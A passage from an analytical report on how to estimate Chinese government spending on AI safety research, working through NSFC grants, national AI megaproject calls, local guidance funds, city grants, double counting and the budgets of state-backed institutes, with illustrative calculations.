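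The business programme has more than three times the total budget of the 2023 programme, but a slightly smaller budget per year because it runs longer.

The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (March 2026) describes a recent NSFC funding call on using AI for scientific discovery, in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The individual grants were again fairly modest, even though the Chinese government gives this subject high priority. So the small size of the 2023 safety project is not by itself evidence that the NSFC considered safety unimportant.

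Larger sums may come from the NSFC's "major projects", which are separate from the national megaprojects. In June 2026 the news site ScienceNet listed the release of the first major-project guidelines under the 2026–2030 plan. It is not yet known how much of this money, if any, will go to AI safety. Under the previous plan, the NSFC offered 75 topics across nine departments in a July 2023 notice. Each project would last five years and could have up to five sub-projects. If the new projects have the same structure, a sub-project on safety could be part of a major project with a quite different title. An analyst would then have to find the sub-project's budget and divide it by five to get a yearly figure.

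### Counting grants one by one

A bottom-up count of safety grants begins with a search, because there are too many grants to read. At two minutes per abstract, reading the 2026 grants alone would take more than 2,300 hours. Subject codes can narrow the search. The NSFC files AI under the code F06. The review *2023年度人工智能领域国家自然科学基金项目申请与资助情况综述* breaks down 2023 AI applications and awards by code and host institution. But applicants to the December 2023 programme could choose a code under either F06 or F02 (computer science), so a search limited to F06 could miss the one project on alignment.

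Keywords have the opposite problem, since the obvious ones are all common outside AI safety:

| Search term | Meaning | What else it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 | safety or security | food safety, mine safety, network security |
| 对齐 | alignment | matching images with text |
| 可解释 | explainable, interpretable | models for medical diagnosis |
| 鲁棒 | robust | control systems for robots and power grids |

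Searching for 安全 together with 大模型 ("large model") would exclude grants for mine and food safety, but it would also exclude safety research on smaller systems.

The next step is to read the remaining abstracts and sort them by fixed rules. Concordia AI did this for research papers, and its method would work for grants with few changes. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it included only papers on large models or on AI models for scientific research, and left out topics such as data security and protecting model weights from theft. It accepted that this would exclude many relevant papers on smaller models because it wanted a clearly defined set. It then sorted the papers into alignment, robustness, "systemic safety" (which includes cyberattacks and scientific misuse) and monitoring (which includes evaluation and interpretability). For grants, the narrow total would include alignment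 and severe misuse, and the middle total would add robustness and monitoring.

The NSFC's programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI can't be classified as safety research by its title alone. According to the 2023 guide, *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告*, the programme aims to address deep learning's poor robustness, poor interpretability and dependence on large amounts of data. It funds research on how deep learning works, on new methods that combine rules with learning, and on applications in science. The summary in CSET's English translation lists medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics as prominent applications. Probably none of this counts under the narrow definition, though much of the work on deep learning and explainable methods would count under the middle one. Counting every grant under the programme because its title contains "explainable" would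 also include models of new materials.

An analyst then has to make the amounts comparable. Direct costs are what the research uses, such as equipment, materials and travel, while indirect costs are the host institution's overheads. The 2 million yuan per project in the business programme covers only direct costs. The call for the December 2023 programme lists 500,000 yuan per project, with no indication of whether this includes overheads. If overheads were, for example, 20 percent of direct costs, the business programme would cost the NSFC 12 million yuan rather than 10 million. The analyst can add up direct costs alone or estimate overheads throughout, but should not mix the two.

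Dividing each grant by its duration gives a yearly average, but not the actual spending in each year. The list of awards is a better source than the call for proposals because the NSFC may fund fewer projects than it announced.

### Two opposite errors

Even a careful count will miss safety research funded by general AI grants, and it may include the full value of grants that mention safety only in passing. Suppose a university holds two grants. One provides 600,000 yuan for "reasoning in large language models", and the team uses a third of the money to test whether models conceal their reasoning. The other provides 3 million yuan for medical imaging. Its abstract mentions "safe and trustworthy AI", and the team spends 100,000 yuan on robustness tests. A keyword search for "safe" would find only the imaging grant, giving a total of 3 million yuan. The university actually spends 300,000 yuan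 on safety research, two thirds of it from the grant the search missed.

One way to reduce both errors is to count only a fraction of each grant, though an abstract rarely gives much basis for choosing the fraction. Another is to start from the researchers. Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually guide the research, and identified 11 groups with a record of work on the safety of advanced AI, most of them in universities. An analyst could look up these researchers' grants and check which ones their safety papers acknowledge. This would find grants whose titles don't mention safety, but the analyst would still have to decide what fraction of each grant to count, since a single grant may support a dozen papers of which only two are about safety.

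Under the narrow definition, missed research may well be the larger error. Researchers in the general program propose their own topics, so a grant on AI safety would not appear in any call for proposals. If one in a thousand of the program's roughly 26,000 new grants in 2026 concerned AI safety, that would be 26 grants, more than four times the number of projects in the December 2023 program. This rate is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how easily ordinary grants could outnumber those in the special program that attracted attention.

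## The national AI megaproject, where safety is bundled with other research

Unlike in the NSFC's general program, officials and expert advisers in the megaproject for new-generation AI decide what they want built, and teams compete to build it. The sums are much larger, but safety is often one of many requirements in a project about something else, so even a complete list of projects would not show how much of the money goes to safety.

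### How the June 2026 call works

In June 2026 the megaproject's office invited applications for its first batch of projects that year. According to the notice, which ScienceNet reprinted, a team applies for one task in an attached guideline, and its project must cover all the targets listed there. A project has one leader and generally at most five sub-tasks and ten participating institutions. Before applying, the participants sign an agreement on how they will divide the work and the money.

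Teams could apply from 23 June to 17 July and needed a recommendation from a ministry, a provincial science department or a similar body. Experts hear presentations and choose among the applicants. The office then assesses the winning projects at key stages to decide whether and how to keep supporting them, so the state may not spend the full amount even after an award is signed.

The rule that applications must cover all of a task's targets makes safety funding hard to identify. A university group that only wants to test models for dangerous behaviour can't apply for just the safety part of a larger task. It has to join a team that builds everything else, and its budget appears in the team's agreement, which goes to the office but isn't published.

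The guideline itself takes some finding. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), an English summary of the call, refers applicants to an online login or the university's grants office for the full text. South China Agricultural University has put a copy on its website. This document, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026) by the Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence, contains four research directions with six tasks. All of them concern the use of AI in science, and all projects run for two years. There is no budget for the call, for any direction or task, or for a single project. The only hint of size is the number of projects:

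| Direction | Task | Projects, at most | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery system | AI agents for nine areas of science | 18 | "safe operation" |
| Scientific data platform | Data tools and datasets for ten disciplines | 10 | none |
| Scientific data platform | Data from large research facilities | 10 | none |
| Computing platform | Storage systems | 1 | none |
| Computing platform | Programming framework | 1 | none |
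| Safe and trustworthy services | Detecting and repairing hallucinations | 3 | the whole task |

Teams that take on the last task have to build tools that catch invented references, reasoning that contradicts known science, experiments that can't be carried out, and tampering with external tools. Their targets include detecting at least 90 percent of fake citations and lowering the average rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by at least 15 percent. This is evaluation and robustness work, so it counts under the middle definition of AI safety but hardly at all under the narrow one. The task's title contains 对齐 ("alignment"), but the teams have to align a model's output with scientific mechanisms, which has little to do with whether the model pursues what its developers intend.

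The AI agents in the first task have to form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. A central system must be able to schedule, coordinate and safely run the agents. The numerical targets are a success rate of at least 95 percent on the main tasks of a field, a threefold rise in research efficiency, at least 30,000 users and at least five scientific breakthroughs. None of these concerns safety, so a team could presumably meet them all while spending very little on safe operation.

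If only the hallucination task counts, safety makes up one of four directions (25 percent), one of six tasks (17 percent) or three of 43 projects (7 percent). These shares differ more than threefold, and none can be converted to yuan without a funding total. The batch may also not represent the whole megaproject, because the office issues several batches. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced another in November 2025.

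### Earlier calls that did publish a budget

China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which issued the megaproject's earlier calls, used to include a total. Its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018) gives the 870 million yuan from which Colvin and colleagues derived their $82 million. None of the call's 16 tasks is mainly about safety. One, on new kinds of neural network, includes their security and their weakness to hostile inputs among other topics. Another, on combining human and machine intelligence, has half a sentence about avoiding bad decisions and loss of control (系统失控) caused by the limits of AI. This is probably the closest that any of the published calls comes to the narrow definition.

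Two years later, safety became a separate task. The ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* (2020) planned 560 million yuan for 22 tasks, including an "AI safety theory and verification platform". Teams had to develop methods for testing deep-learning systems, proving mathematically that the systems behave as specified, and training them to withstand malicious inputs. The proofs had to work for models with at least a million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

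If every task received the same amount, this one would get 25.5 million yuan over three to five years, or 5 to 8.5 million a year. The total would be about fifty times the 500,000 yuan the NSFC planned for its one-year alignment project, and the yearly amount would be 10 to 17 times as large. But the money would pay for research on robustness and verification, and it would count as safety spending only under the middle and broad definitions.

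The next call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), included a task on machine learning that protects private data. Most of this work is data security and counts only under the broad definition, but the task also covers defences against hostile inputs and poisoned training data, which count under the middle definition. In *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), the task with the most obviously relevant title is on legislation for "trustworthy AI". It covers audits of algorithms, risk classes for AI products and the law on self-driving cars. None of the three definitions clearly includes legal research, so an analyst would have to decide whether to count it.

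| Call | Central budget, million yuan | Tasks | Equal share per task, million yuan | Task closest to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | 54.4 | none of its own |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 25.5 | AI safety theory and verification |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 25.4 | Data security and privacy |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 29.5 | Legislation for trustworthy AI |
| June 2026 | not published | 6 | unknown | Detecting and repairing hallucinations |

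The published budgets fell by 46 percent between 2018 and 2022, which fits the decline that Recorded Future described. It is impossible to tell from the 2026 guideline whether they have risen since.

Some of the key programs also published budgets. One of them, "Cyberspace Security Governance" (网络空间安全治理), has *anquan* in its title, but it mostly funds research on the internet rather than AI systems, so it falls outside even the broad definition. The ministry's *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) planned 255 million yuan for 15 projects, and the 2023 call planned 228 million for 19 tasks. The research covered internet infrastructure, data, harmful online content and new technologies, and individual tasks on new technologies might qualify as AI safety. Counting the whole 2023 call would add about nine times the equal share of the 2020 task that was about AI safety.

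### Splitting the budget of a bundled task

Another task in the 2020 call shows the difficulty with bundling. It was for software that lets at least 100 unmanned machines work together, for example in disaster relief or deliveries. The system had to cope with strong interference, let machines join and leave, and plan in real time. Every project had to deliver both this system and at least three safety tests of the machines' autonomous coordination. The word for "safety" is again *anquan*, so these could be security tests.

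The call doesn't include a breakdown of how much of this money is for safety, so one can count none of the task's budget, all of it, or some fraction such as a fifth. The table shows the results under two estimates of the task's budget. The first divides the 560 million yuan equally among the 22 tasks. The second divides it equally among 60 projects, the most the ministry was willing to fund, two of which could be for this task.

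| Share counted as safety | Equal division among tasks, million yuan | Equal division among projects, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A fifth | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| All | 25.5 | 18.7 |

Counting none of the funding as safety research is reasonable if the tests are the routine checks that any engineer would run on a swarm of drones. A keyword search that found "safety tests" would count all of it, which is hard to defend. The one-fifth share is a placeholder, and a tenth or a third would be as easy to justify.

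Nothing in the 2020 call supports equal division either. It is only a convention, and it fails for one task in the 2022 call. The ministry reserved 40 million yuan for that task, which was to fund up to eight projects by young scientists at no more than 5 million each. Equal division would give it 29.5 million, about a quarter too little. The amounts for the other 15 tasks are not public, but they very likely differed too, since the call included both drafting proposals for AI legislation and the more expensive work of designing and manufacturing a prototype chip.

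Another method is to count the topics within a task. For the 2022 task on foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many uses), the ministry listed seven topics, from new architectures to model compression. One was interpretability, meant to make the models much more trustworthy. Setting aside the 40 million yuan for young scientists and dividing the rest equally gives each remaining task 28.8 million yuan, and a seventh of that is 4.1 million. This looks more precise than "a fifth", but it assumes that each listed topic had an equal share of the task's budget. The ministry also made an exception for this task by letting teams choose among the topics, so a project might have been entirely about interpretability or not have covered it at all.

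The agreements between participants would allow a much better estimate. If one of a project's five sub-tasks were safety testing, that sub-task's budget would be a fair estimate of the safety spending, though it would miss any safety work in the other four. Without those agreements, an analyst should report a range from none of the project's funding to all of it, and label any figure in between an assumption.

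### What co-funding adds, and what the rules rule out

For each of the six tasks in the June 2026 call, including the one on hallucinations, teams must bring at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan of central money. In 2018 the required ratio of other funding to central money was 1:1 for general technologies and 2:1 for chips, with no requirement for basic theory. In 2020 it was 2:1 for the task on AI safety.

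The higher the co-funding ratio, the more misleading a project's total budget is as a measure of public spending. Suppose each of the three hallucination projects gets 10 million yuan from the central government (an invented figure). With co-funding, each has a budget of at least 50 million. An official could truthfully announce 150 million yuan for trustworthy AI, though the central government would be paying only 30 million of it.

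The notice reprinted by ScienceNet also restricts where the other money can come from. Contributing companies must submit three years of audited accounts and a written pledge. Their contribution should in principle be cash, and it may not come from central or local government funding for other projects, or from assets bought with that funding. For example, a company can't count a city grant for another AI project, or servers bought with that grant, as its own contribution.

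If teams follow the rule, it should prevent one kind of double counting, where the same yuan appears both as a city's grant for one project and as a company's contribution to another. It also makes contributions easier to value, because the value of cash is clearer than the value of using a laboratory.

But the rule leaves several gaps. It covers only government project money, so it may not affect a public institute's general funding or the capital that a state investment fund has put into a company. A state-owned firm can contribute its own cash. A company can also spend a city's grant on work it would otherwise have paid for itself, and contribute the cash it saves. And because the rule restricts project money from outside the project, it may allow a local government to support the same project directly. Such local matching money would be public and would have to be added to the central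 amount.

The rule also cannot prevent double counting by analysts. Adding a company's announced AI spending to the full budgets of megaprojects counts the company's contributions twice, even if it kept careful accounts. The safest figure for a megaproject is the central funding (国拨经费) alone, with local contributions added separately where a budget identifies them.

### "Public projects"

The title of the June 2026 call limits it to "public projects" (公开项目), which suggests that the megaproject may also have non-public ones, though no known source shows that it does. "Public" may mean only that anyone eligible can apply, since most of the six tasks are open to "public competition" (公开竞争).

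Other programmes also use the label "public". A guideline for the national cybersecurity megaproject has "public class" (公开类) in its title, which suggests that there are other classes. A 2023 call for "public projects" under a key programme on social governance included a budget of 375 million yuan, so the label doesn't explain why the 2026 guideline has no budget. The ministry marked the 2023 call as visible only to registered users of its application system, so "public" described the projects, not the document.

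The AI megaproject's official aims include much wider use of AI in national defence. This makes unpublished projects plausible, but it does not establish that they exist, what they cost or whether any concern safety.

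## Local governments and guidance funds

In May 2018 the city of Tianjin announced 100 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) for artificial intelligence. Commentators compared this with US government spending on AI research. The 2020 US budget request included just under $1 billion for that purpose, so one Chinese city seemed to be spending about fifteen times as much as the US government.

Colvin and colleagues say such a comparison is likely to be misleading because the Tianjin money did not appear to be annual, limited to research, from the central government, or actual spending.

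### The Tianjin fund

Press reports from the time support these objections. China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds* describes investment in emerging industries such as robots, hardware and software, with 30 billion yuan for intelligent devices and the upgrading of traditional industries. According to *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by Chayora, the city planned to raise the money from financial organisations, private companies and other investors.

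A year earlier, Tianjin had put 20 billion yuan into a similar fund, the Haihe industry fund, and financial institutions had promised another 100 billion over five years, according to Caixin Global's *Tianjin Jumps On Industry-Fund Bandwagon* (2017). If the city paid the same share of the AI fund (one sixth), it would contribute 16.7 billion yuan. Most guidance funds are supposed to spend their capital over as long as ten years. Over ten years, the city's contribution would average about 1.7 billion yuan ($260 million) a year, which is less than 2 percent of the headline figure, and it would buy shares in companies.

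It is unclear what became of the fund, and no figure is known for what it raised or paid out. Global Trade Alert's *Municipal government releases plan promising $14bn to artificial intelligence (AI) industry* lists a three-year Tianjin plan from October 2018, with an end date of 31 December 2020. The $14 billion was roughly 100 billion yuan at the time, so this is probably the same promise in a new document. The 100 billion yuan in Tianjin's draft AI plan for 2025 to 2027 is a revenue target for the city's core AI companies, not a fund.

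Shanghai announced an AI fund of the same size in 2018. *Shanghai launches AI investment fund* (He, 2019) reports that it started in August 2019 with 10 billion yuan, a tenth of the target. State-owned enterprises and private equity firms led the fund.

### What guidance funds may have put into AI companies in 2018

Acharya and Arnold made a similar set of deductions for the whole country. They began with 48 large funds that seemed to focus on AI or on strategic or emerging technologies in general:

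| Step | Assumption | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Combined targets of the 48 funds | – | 628 |
| Capital raised by late 2018 | at most a third of the target | 209 |
| Capital invested in 2018 | a fifth of what the funds had raised | about 40 |
| Investment in AI businesses | 5 to 20 percent | 2–8 |

The third comes from reports on guidance funds in general. Many targets were never realistic. One fund in Hubei had a target of attracting a trillion yuan in total, about a third of the province's yearly economic output.

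Acharya and Arnold based the pace of investment on the national chip fund, known as the "Big Fund", which is not strictly a guidance fund but has good records. It had invested 61 percent of its initial capital after three and a half years, or about 17 percent a year, so a fifth a year is slightly high even for this fund, which invested unusually fast. Assuming instead that a fund invests evenly over ten years, a tenth each year, would halve the estimate.

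The AI share has the least evidence to support it. The NSFC and the key programs spent several percent of their money on AI, and Acharya and Arnold assumed that the guidance funds spent about twice that share. They consider the result a generous upper bound and suspect that the real figure was lower.

In May 2026 the Fujian finance department replied to a provincial deputy who had asked for support for an AI industrial park. The reply, *关于省十四届人大四次会议第20261657号建议的答复* (2026), gives unusually clear figures that allow a rough check of the earlier steps. Under a 2024 plan, Fujian aims to have guidance funds totalling 130 billion yuan by 2029. By the end of March 2026 it had set up 37 new funds. Investors had committed 43.1 billion yuan and paid in 16.8 billion, and direct investments came to 12.3 billion.

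The commitments are a third of the target, as Acharya and Arnold assumed. The investments are 9.5 percent of the target, or 4 to 8 percent a year, since the plan was 1.25 to 2.25 years old. The American estimate implies 6.7 percent (a fifth of a third), so these two steps look reasonable, at least for Fujian. We can't check the AI share against the province's figures, because the funds cover many industries and the department says only that some of them can support AI.

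National counts suggest that funds have since come closer to their targets. By early 2020 they had raised 4.76 trillion of a planned 11 trillion yuan, or 43 percent, according to CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*. Zero2IPO's *清科2022年度盘点* (2023) reports commitments of 6.51 trillion yuan against targets of 12.84 trillion at the end of 2022, or 51 percent. If the 2018 calculation assumed that funds raised half of their targets instead of a third, it would yield $3 to 12 billion.

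Colvin and colleagues estimate that all venture capital investment in Chinese AI companies, including private money, was about $6 billion in 2018. Guidance funds' investment could in principle have exceeded this, because they also invest in established companies and industrial parks, but $8 billion looks high. By contrast, the $21 billion a year in SCCEI's brief is far above the range, probably in good part because the brief defines AI companies broadly.

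The public portion of the $2 to 8 billion depends on whether outside investors pay in at the same pace as the government. If they do, the government share of 20 to 30 percent that Luong reports would come to $0.4 to 2.4 billion. If the government pays its full share but outside investors hold back, leaving the fund at a third of its target, public money would make up 60 to 90 percent of the capital.

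Acharya and Arnold do not call any of this research spending, because as far as they know the funds don't earmark their investments for research, and the companies probably spend only a fraction on it. They compare the funds to private investors in AI businesses. Anyone who counted the Chinese funds would also have to count private investment in American AI companies, and Acharya and Arnold expect that comparison to favour the United States. The government can also get back money it puts into a fund, unlike a ministry's grant to a university. Colvin and colleagues explain that when a company does well, the fund's manager may buy out the government's stake at a fixed return.

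A company could use state investment to test its models for dangerous behaviour. An analyst would need the company's own accounts to know whether it did, and most companies don't publish what they spend on safety.

### Funds announced in 2025 and 2026

State investment in AI has grown, and ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes hundreds of billions of yuan in state commitments to AI ventures over eighteen months. The most prominent fund is the national AI industry investment fund, which Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) puts at 60.06 billion yuan. Its registered business is private equity investment, investment management and asset management. An industry ministry official said the fund would buy stakes in early-stage AI projects, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion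 into early-stage projects* (2025).

Beijing followed in February 2025 with a fund of up to 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics. Zhang (2025), in *Beijing Sets Up USD13.7 Billion Fund to Invest in AI, Robotics Startups*, reports that the fund has a 15-year horizon and that the city wants to steer private capital into research on key technologies as well as industrial projects. Even at full size, the fund would invest an average of 6.7 billion yuan a year, of which 1.3 to 2 billion would be public money if the public share is the usual 20 to 30 percent.

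In April 2026, Guangzhou formed a 20 billion yuan fund for AI models specialised in particular industries. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) describes the city's own part as a "small investment" meant to attract "large capital" from the private sector. Shanghai's Pudong district has a 2 billion yuan fund for very young companies, with a first tranche of 500 million yuan, according to *Pudong launches fund to boost AI industry* (Pudong New Area government, 2025).

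None of these funds is known to have safety as a stated purpose. Some may still buy shares in companies that sell model testing or content filters, but this would be an investment in the safety industry and would support safety research only indirectly.

### City and district research money

Local governments also give ordinary research grants, which are far smaller. In April 2025 the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly invited proposals for basic research on large models, offering 500,000 yuan per project for one year. That October the commission approved 21 projects with 9.75 million yuan of city money, an average of 464,000 each.

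The listed projects include robots that learn on their own, models for diagnosing brain diseases, and long-term planning by AI agents. One project is about giving language models a memory and tracing where the memory's contents come from. This might count as interpretability under the middle definition of AI safety, but it might also be a way to make the models more useful, and the title is not enough to decide. The project therefore adds either nothing or about half a million yuan to a total for safety research spending.

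Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area, a district-level zone also called E-Town, has a programme with a clearer link to safety. Under its 2026 guide for AI innovation platforms, an organisation can receive up to 10 million yuan a year for running a platform that serves the AI industry. One of the two eligible types is for research on standards and can offer six services: drafting standards, explaining policy, providing evaluation and certification, advising on compliance, supplying solutions, and assessing risks.

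Evaluation and risk assessment could fall under the middle definition if they concern how models behave. If a platform received the maximum and divided it equally among all six services, these two would account for 3.3 million yuan. But certifying a company's product is a commercial service, so an analyst who counts only research could reasonably put the figure at zero. An analyst who counts the whole platform would get 10 million yuan, slightly more than Shanghai paid for all 21 of its projects on large models.

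In other cases only a name is public. A document from the people's congress of Guangzhou's Tianhe district mentions a municipal AI *anquan* (safety or security) initiative called Yunshan (云山), but no budget for it is known.

Cities also hand out vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for computing or AI services. E-Town sets aside 100 million yuan a year for "model vouchers". According to the guide for the first half of 2026, these refund up to half the cost of using an AI model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, in fields such as health care, education and manufacturing. The model must be registered with the national internet regulator, but the vouchers only subsidise the use of approved models and don't fund research into whether they are safe. The scheme is more than ten times as large as Shanghai's basic research programme, so it would dominate a total of local "AI support" that didn't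 separate out safety research.

City grants can have co-funding rules like the megaproject's. Under a 2025 Shanghai call for information technology projects, a company that leads a project on basic software for scientific computing must add at least two yuan for every yuan it requests, so a project with the maximum grant of 2 million yuan has a total budget of at least 6 million.

### Counting the same money twice

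Suppose a university laboratory wins a central grant of 10 million yuan to test AI agents for dangerous behaviour, and the city adds 5 million for the same project. The laboratory's annual report gives a total income of 40 million yuan. This includes both grants, another 15 million in general support from the city, and 10 million from companies. Several totals are possible:

| What the analyst counts | Million yuan |
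|---|---|
| The central grant | 10 |
| The central grant and the city's match | 15 |
| All public income of the laboratory | 30 |
| All income of the laboratory | 40 |
| The central grant, the city's match and all income | 55 |

The last figure is wrong because it counts 15 million yuan twice and includes the companies' money. The mistake is easy to make if a ministry, a city and a laboratory each correctly report one of the three numbers. The best figure for public spending on the safety project is 15 million yuan, though some of the general support probably pays for the salaries and computers that the project uses.

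Some rules limit double funding, but they do little to prevent the same money from being counted twice. Shanghai's 2026 call for "AI+" projects excludes projects that already have other city money, but not those with central money. In Beijing, the city's science foundation runs joint funds with districts such as Haidian and Chaoyang, and one with a pharmaceutical company. Under its August 2026 notice, the foundation offers 1 or 3 million yuan for key projects and 300,000 yuan for small ones. If a district lists its contribution in its own accounts and the foundation lists the full grants, adding the two counts the district's money twice.

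Investment funds make the total harder to establish because they invest in each other. The national AI fund gets part of its capital from the third phase of the Big Fund, so adding the full size of both counts that capital twice. In January 2026, three Shanghai funds chose 17 smaller funds, six of them for AI, and planned to put in 4.71 billion yuan. The smaller funds have a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The 22.89 billion already includes the 4.71 billion, so adding them to get 27.6 billion overstates the total by 4.71 billion. A new national venture capital fund has three tiers, and China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025) puts each of its three regional funds at more than 50 billion yuan. The same money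 could be counted in the national fund, a regional fund and a local one.

Counting only central grants would avoid these problems, but it would leave out a third of the safety project's public money in the invented laboratory. Local governments provide about two thirds of public science spending nationally. If they also provided two thirds of the public money for AI safety, the total would be three times the amount in central grants. There is no evidence that the split is the same for AI safety, but some local programmes are large. Shanghai's programme for basic research on large models, at 9.75 million yuan, was more than three times the size of the NSFC's national programme on generative AI from December 2023, and a search of central grants would miss it.

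## State-backed institutes without a published safety budget

Lists of grants also omit the safety research that a state-backed institute pays for out of its general income. According to ChinaTalk, China's largest AI safety institutions are all government bodies or government-backed, and none of them works mainly on safety. To estimate their safety spending, an analyst therefore needs each institute's accounts and a way to separate safety research from its other work.

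The table has no figure for the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CnAISDA, and the reasons differ. The laboratory must have a budget, because it employs researchers and trains large models, but no published version is known. CnAISDA started without a budget.

### What is public about the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Of the large institutions, Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to specialising in safety. ChinaTalk reports that it has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI and released a safety platform called Shu'an (书安) in 2026. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, a national standards committee. But the laboratory also develops the InternLM family of language models, so its total budget would only give an upper limit on its safety spending, probably far above the actual amount.

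*Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that the ceremony where the city's acting mayor unveiled the laboratory also included the signing of investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan. The deals were for eight AI investment funds and 36 industrial projects by companies such as Baidu and Huawei, so the sum is not the laboratory's funding.

The obvious place to look for city funding is the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's 2026 budget. It totals 7.58 billion yuan and covers 27 units, from a science museum to an institute for cerebrovascular disease, but the laboratory isn't one of them. The budget lists items as small as 50,000 yuan for updating an exhibition from the commission's archives, so a lack of detail doesn't explain the laboratory's absence. The laboratory may come under another department, or appear elsewhere under a legal name that differs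 from the one on its papers.

The commission could still be paying the laboratory out of project money. Three lines of its budget, "special basic research", "special technology base" and "high-technology research", consist entirely of project spending and add up to 4.03 billion yuan, or 53 percent of the total. The tables don't list the recipients, so outsiders couldn't tell if these lines included a transfer of 500 million yuan to the laboratory.

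The laboratory also helps to run the city's programme of basic research on large models. The call for proposals presents the programme as a way to make better use of the laboratory as a platform for innovation, but the grants go to the applicants. According to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025), the laboratory negotiates the expected results and the method of assessment with each winning team, and a team loses its grant if they can't agree. Projects rated "excellent" may get a second phase worth 1 million or 250,000 yuan, depending on the topic. Adding these grants to the laboratory's income would mean counting other people's research, though the staff time spent on negotiations is presumably a cost to the laboratory.

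Procurement notices could show what the laboratory pays for computers. No notices from the laboratory itself are known, which is weak evidence that it doesn't issue any. It may buy servers under its legal name, or rent computing from a company.

### A Shanghai institute with itemised accounts

Another Shanghai research institute, the city's centre for brain science, publishes far more. Shanghai set it up in 2018 as the city's first "new-type R&D institution". According to the centre's 2025 budget, it is an independent legal entity and a public institution (事业单位) under the science commission. Public institutions are state bodies, such as research institutes and museums, that provide services and are not government offices.

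The centre's 2026 budget is 78.4 million yuan. The city provides 19.4 million directly, 57 million is income from the centre's professional activities, and 2 million comes from other sources. The commission's budget describes three of the centre's projects: 3 million yuan for mapping the brain, 1.18 million for research on how children's brains develop, and 1 million for stimulating the brain to treat conditions such as insomnia and stroke. These add up to the 5.18 million yuan on one line of the centre's own accounts. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its budget in this form and had a project called "safety evaluation platform", anyone could look up how much was budgeted for it.

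Even so, the centre's accounts don't show how much of its money is public. It is officially "fully funded" from the government budget, but the direct appropriation makes up only a quarter of its income. The centre intends to spend the 57 million yuan on basic research, and its duties include work for the national megaproject on brain science, so much of this income may well be public grant money. The budget doesn't identify who pays it, so the public share could be anything from 25 percent to nearly all.

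The direct appropriation also fell by 31 percent from 2025 to 2026, because the centre had less budgeted for one-off projects. A single year's figure can be a poor guide to what such an institute normally gets.

Other institutes publish similar documents. The Shandong AI research institute's 2023 budget has separate tables for projects and procurement, and a brain science institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has published its 2026 budget. So an institute can publish its budget even if it works on AI or is a new-type R&D institution. All three institutes have a parent organisation within the government's budget system: the Shanghai commission, the Shandong Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Institutes without such a parent may have a different duty to disclose, or none that covers a full budget.

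### Estimating safety spending from staff and computing

Without published accounts, an outsider can estimate an institute's safety spending by multiplying the number of safety staff by the full cost per person and adding the cost of the computing they use. The evidence for each of these inputs is rather weak.

The staff count has to come from author lists, staff pages and job advertisements. Some people listed on the laboratory's papers may be students or employees of a partner university, who cost the laboratory little or nothing. Others may work on safety only part of the time. An engineer may train InternLM to refuse requests for help with a chemical weapon and to avoid forbidden political topics in the same week, and only the first task counts under the narrow definition. The count should therefore be in full-time equivalents, so that two people who each spend half their time on safety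 count as one.

The full cost per person includes pay, insurance and a share of running costs such as buildings and administration. Job advertisements may give the pay. The published Shanghai budgets are a rough guide to running costs. In the part of the budget that covers basic operations, the commission's units together spend 23 yuan on running costs for every 100 yuan on staff. The brain science centre spends 88 yuan, mostly on property management. Its ratio is probably too high to apply to other institutes, because its staff costs cover only employees on the official payroll, while its buildings presumably also house people paid from project money.

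A public tender gives an indication of what computing costs. In 2025, ShanghaiTech University invited bids of up to 40 million yuan for 31 servers with graphics processors and supporting equipment. That is about 1.29 million yuan per server, or 258,000 yuan a year if a server lasts five years, before electricity. The price paid may have been below this maximum, and a laboratory that buys many more servers may pay less for each. It is harder to establish how many servers the safety researchers use. Papers sometimes describe the hardware for an experiment, but not the failed runs that came before it.

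The table combines these inputs. The staff numbers, server numbers and pay are invented, so the totals illustrate the method and are not estimates of the laboratory's spending.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, full-time equivalents | 50 | 150 | invented |
| Pay and insurance per person, yuan | 400,000 | 800,000 | invented |
| Running costs, as a share of pay | 23% | 88% | two Shanghai budgets |
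| Staff costs, million yuan | 24.6 | 225.6 | calculated |
| Servers used for safety | 10 | 100 | invented |
| Yearly cost per server, yuan | 258,000 | 258,000 | ShanghaiTech tender |
| Computing costs, million yuan | 2.6 | 25.8 | calculated |
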